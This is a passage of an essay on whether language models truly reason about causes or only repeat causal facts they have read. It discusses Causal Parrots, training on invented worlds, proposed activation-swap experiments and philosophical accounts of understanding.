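*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models get correct causal answers from text that already states them. For example, one can discover that higher altitude causes lower temperature by measuring both in many places and working out which affects which, or one can read it on Wikipedia. On this view, language models learn it by reading.

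This seems to get round the theorem that data about associations can't answer questions about interventions, because the text describes what interventions do. Zečević and colleagues formalise the idea with a "meta" causal model, whose variables are facts about another causal model. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, probably because wealth increases both. Data on chocolate and laureates alone can't show that eating more chocolate would make no difference. But if a text states that wealth causes both, a language model can answer correctly by repeating it. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever language models answer causal questions correctly, they do it this way.

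The argument explains why a model might answer a question about smoking and cancer correctly but fail when the same question uses made-up words. In related work, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues found that models reading stories often inferred causes from the order of events or from remembered facts instead of from the story itself.

However, the conjecture does not account for every correct answer, and some of the evidence against it comes from Zečević and colleagues. They asked questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 45% of them correctly and GPT-4 answered them all correctly. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. Its training data may have included an earlier version of the questions, as Zečević and colleagues suspect, but a model that has learned that causes form chains and applies this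 to new words is doing more than reciting. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's small transformer is a clearer counterexample, because it answered counterfactual questions about causal models for which its training text contained no counterfactual answers.

Zečević and colleagues also suggest that understanding arguably means learning from measurements rather than from reading. By that standard, most people don't understand that smoking causes cancer, because they learned it from others. It seems fairer to ask what a model can do with a causal fact once it has learned it.

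### Training a model on an invented world

One way to test this is to use facts that no existing text contains. In *CausalLink*, Feng and Rudzicz ask models to intervene on moving shapes that affect one another according to an artificial causal graph. The prompt contains all the information, whereas models normally acquire facts in training. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, trains models on invented facts.

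The benchmark generates a world with a known causal graph, in which every variable is either true or false and follows a logical rule. Researchers fine-tune language models on text describing what happens in this world, then test them on simple predictions, association questions and intervention questions. Because the researchers control the text, they can change the mix of examples and see which abilities appear.

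The models learned individual rules. They also coped with changed conditions if their training had included some examples of those conditions. But they struggled to combine rules into new chains, handle new structures, and apply what they learned in one task to a related one. Suppose an alarm sounds when a door is open and the power is on, and a dog barks when the alarm sounds. A model that struggles to combine rules could learn both of these and still fail to predict that the dog will bark when the door is open and the power is on. The paper concludes that current models absorb local causal information "without forming an accurate internal causal model".

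The design partly answers the parrot objection, because nobody had written about the invented world before the experiment. But Zečević and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model can recite facts from the fine-tuning text. If that text includes answers to intervention questions, the model may need only recall to answer a similar question. If it contains only observations, a correct answer about an intervention requires inference. However, the observations may fit several causal graphs, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model reasoned badly.

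The parrot argument predicts the models' trouble with new chains, since no text states their outcome. But a model might also have stored both rules correctly and failed to combine them when answering. The fine-tuning method may matter too. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct ones. Reinforcement learning generalized better across Pearl's levels, but only for some model sizes and some levels of training question. A benchmark that scores only answers can't show whether a network lacks a causal model or has one and fails to use it.

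### What swapping a variable would add

Suppose a language model reads this: "The switch controls the lamp and the buzzer. The switch is off. Someone lights the lamp by hand. Does the buzzer sound?" The model correctly answers no. It could have reached that answer in several ways.

- **Recall:** the training text contained this question or a very similar one, and the wording brings back the answer.
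- **Shortcut:** the model looks only at the switch. If the switch is off, it answers no.
- **Causal computation:** the model finds what controls the buzzer, works out the state of that controller after the intervention, and answers accordingly.

In a second machine, the switch controls the lamp and the lamp controls the buzzer. Suppose researchers have found one set of activations that seems to represent what controls the buzzer, and another that seems to represent the position of the switch. They copy one set from the run on a source prompt into the run on a base prompt.

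| Base prompt (first machine) | Source prompt | Variable copied | Normal answers, base and source | Recall | Shortcut | Causal computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off, lamp lit by hand | Second machine, switch off | Buzzer's controller | No, no | No | No | Yes |
| Switch off, lamp lit by hand | First machine, switch on | Position of the switch | No, yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Switch on, lamp unscrewed | Second machine, switch on | Buzzer's controller | Yes, yes | Yes | Yes | No |

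In the first row, the swap makes the lamp the buzzer's controller. The lamp is lit, so a model that computes the answer causally should now say yes, although it says no to both prompts on their own. In the third row, the answer should change in the opposite direction, which helps rule out activations that just push the model towards yes. The middle row separates recall from the shortcut, but it is a weaker test because copying the source's answer would have the same effect. Mueller and colleagues point out that the choice of counterfactual input largely determines what such an experiment tests.

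Researchers could also catch this shortcut without looking inside the model, by asking about the second machine with the switch off and the lamp lit by hand. The right answer is yes, and the shortcut gives no. But a model might have learned separate shortcuts for different wordings, and each new question exposes only the shortcuts that fail on it. The swap tests whether the model has a variable for the wiring that it uses the same way for both machines.

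If the answer doesn't change in the first row, that wouldn't establish recall, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong activations. If it does change, they still need the checks for dormant pathways and parasite features. They should also test whether the model treats a lamp found lit differently from one lit by hand, as it must if it represents a causal link.

Experiments of this kind on causal questions seem to be rare. The closest is by Butkus and Kriegeskorte, whose network was trained only on an artificial language. Other researchers have intervened on language models during related tasks. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) keeps a model's written response fixed and replaces activations at certain tokens with those from a run on a changed prompt. In its examples, the output moves towards what the changed prompt would produce.

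*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) copies attention-head activations from runs with written reasoning on 32 maths word problems. Random activations didn't reproduce the improvement, but activations from cross-patching partly did, which suggests that some of what they carry isn't specific to one problem. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) applies patching to code with conflicting signals about its meaning. To separate recall, shortcuts and causal computation, a study would also need a variable such as the buzzer's controller, with a predicted answer for every swap.

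CLadder would be a good starting point, because every question already comes with a causal graph and a program that computes the answer. Models that reason in writing would be harder to study. If a model writes down what controls the buzzer, it can reread this later, so a swap at one token may have no lasting effect. The written reasoning can also be long. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 used about 8,000 tokens for each Corr2Cause question.

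### What understanding requires

How much these experiments matter depends on what we mean by understanding. On one view, a model understands causes if it behaves as something that understands them would. Chen and colleagues measure understanding by behaviour because they find it hard to define understanding or to say how accurate a model must be to have it. The best argument for judging models by behaviour is that we judge people the same way. A teacher decides whether a student understands by asking varied questions, without knowing anything about the student's neurons.

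Well-chosen questions can also reveal much of a model's structure. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (Musker and Pavlick, 2023) tested the two models with stories about household objects, such as a mop made from a stick and thick cloth. According to one theory of human concepts, an object's design history matters mainly because it affects the object's physical structure, so changing the history should make little difference once a story describes the structure. GPT-4's ratings followed this pattern and correlated with human ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.67 for GPT-3 on the same scale. But Musker and Pavlick hesitate to treat success on such tests alone as evidence of human-like processing.

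The usual reply to the behavioural view is Blockhead, a system that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It looks up every answer in an enormous table, so it can pass a conversation test without what most people would call understanding. Defenders of the behavioural view can respond that no real system could store answers to every possible question, so one that passes enough varied tests must be doing something better than looking up answers. This is a good response, but it is hard to know when the tests are varied enough. Corr2Cause has more than 200,000 items, and a model that scored 95 on its test set still did much worse when the letters naming the variables changed.

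Others hold that understanding requires the right internal organisation. The best argument for this view is that we use understanding to explain why someone will handle new cases. If two models have the same score but only one will handle new cases, the explanation must lie in how they work. Zečević and colleagues take a strict position and deny that language models are causal, partly because the models don't specify equations that mirror the world's mechanisms.

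That standard may be too strict, since we say that people understand causes without knowing whether their brains meet it. It is also unclear which organisation is the right one, because a network can implement several algorithms depending on which alignment maps we allow. It is more convincing to require only that the model have some variable for the causal link and use it to answer new questions. The swap with the buzzer tests for this without requiring the model to work like a brain or a set of equations.

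Beckmann and Queloz argue that understanding comes in kinds. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and distinguish three kinds by what a model connects:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.
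- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many memorised facts with a compact mechanism that produces them. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins, quite suddenly, to get new ones right. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time.

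All three can exist in one model alongside memorised text and crude heuristics. Beckmann and Queloz therefore ask which mechanisms handle a given task, rather than whether language models understand in general. This approach fits the mixed results on causal questions better than a single verdict. A model may recognise smoking under many descriptions and store the fact that it causes cancer, yet have no general method for working out the effects of interventions. The models trained on an invented world also seem to have learned particular rules without a general way to combine them.

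This view can accommodate any result if researchers credit every success to a sophisticated mechanism and blame every failure on a heuristic. To avoid this, they need to identify the mechanism independently of whether the answer was right. Swaps could do this, but the results would be harder to interpret if mechanisms work in parallel. If recall and causal computation both contribute to an answer, changing the buzzer's controller might make "yes" more likely, but not enough to change the model's answer. Researchers could test for this by repeating the experiment with the same causal graph and different names. If recall competes with the computation, the swap should change the answer more often for invented devices than for smoking and cancer.
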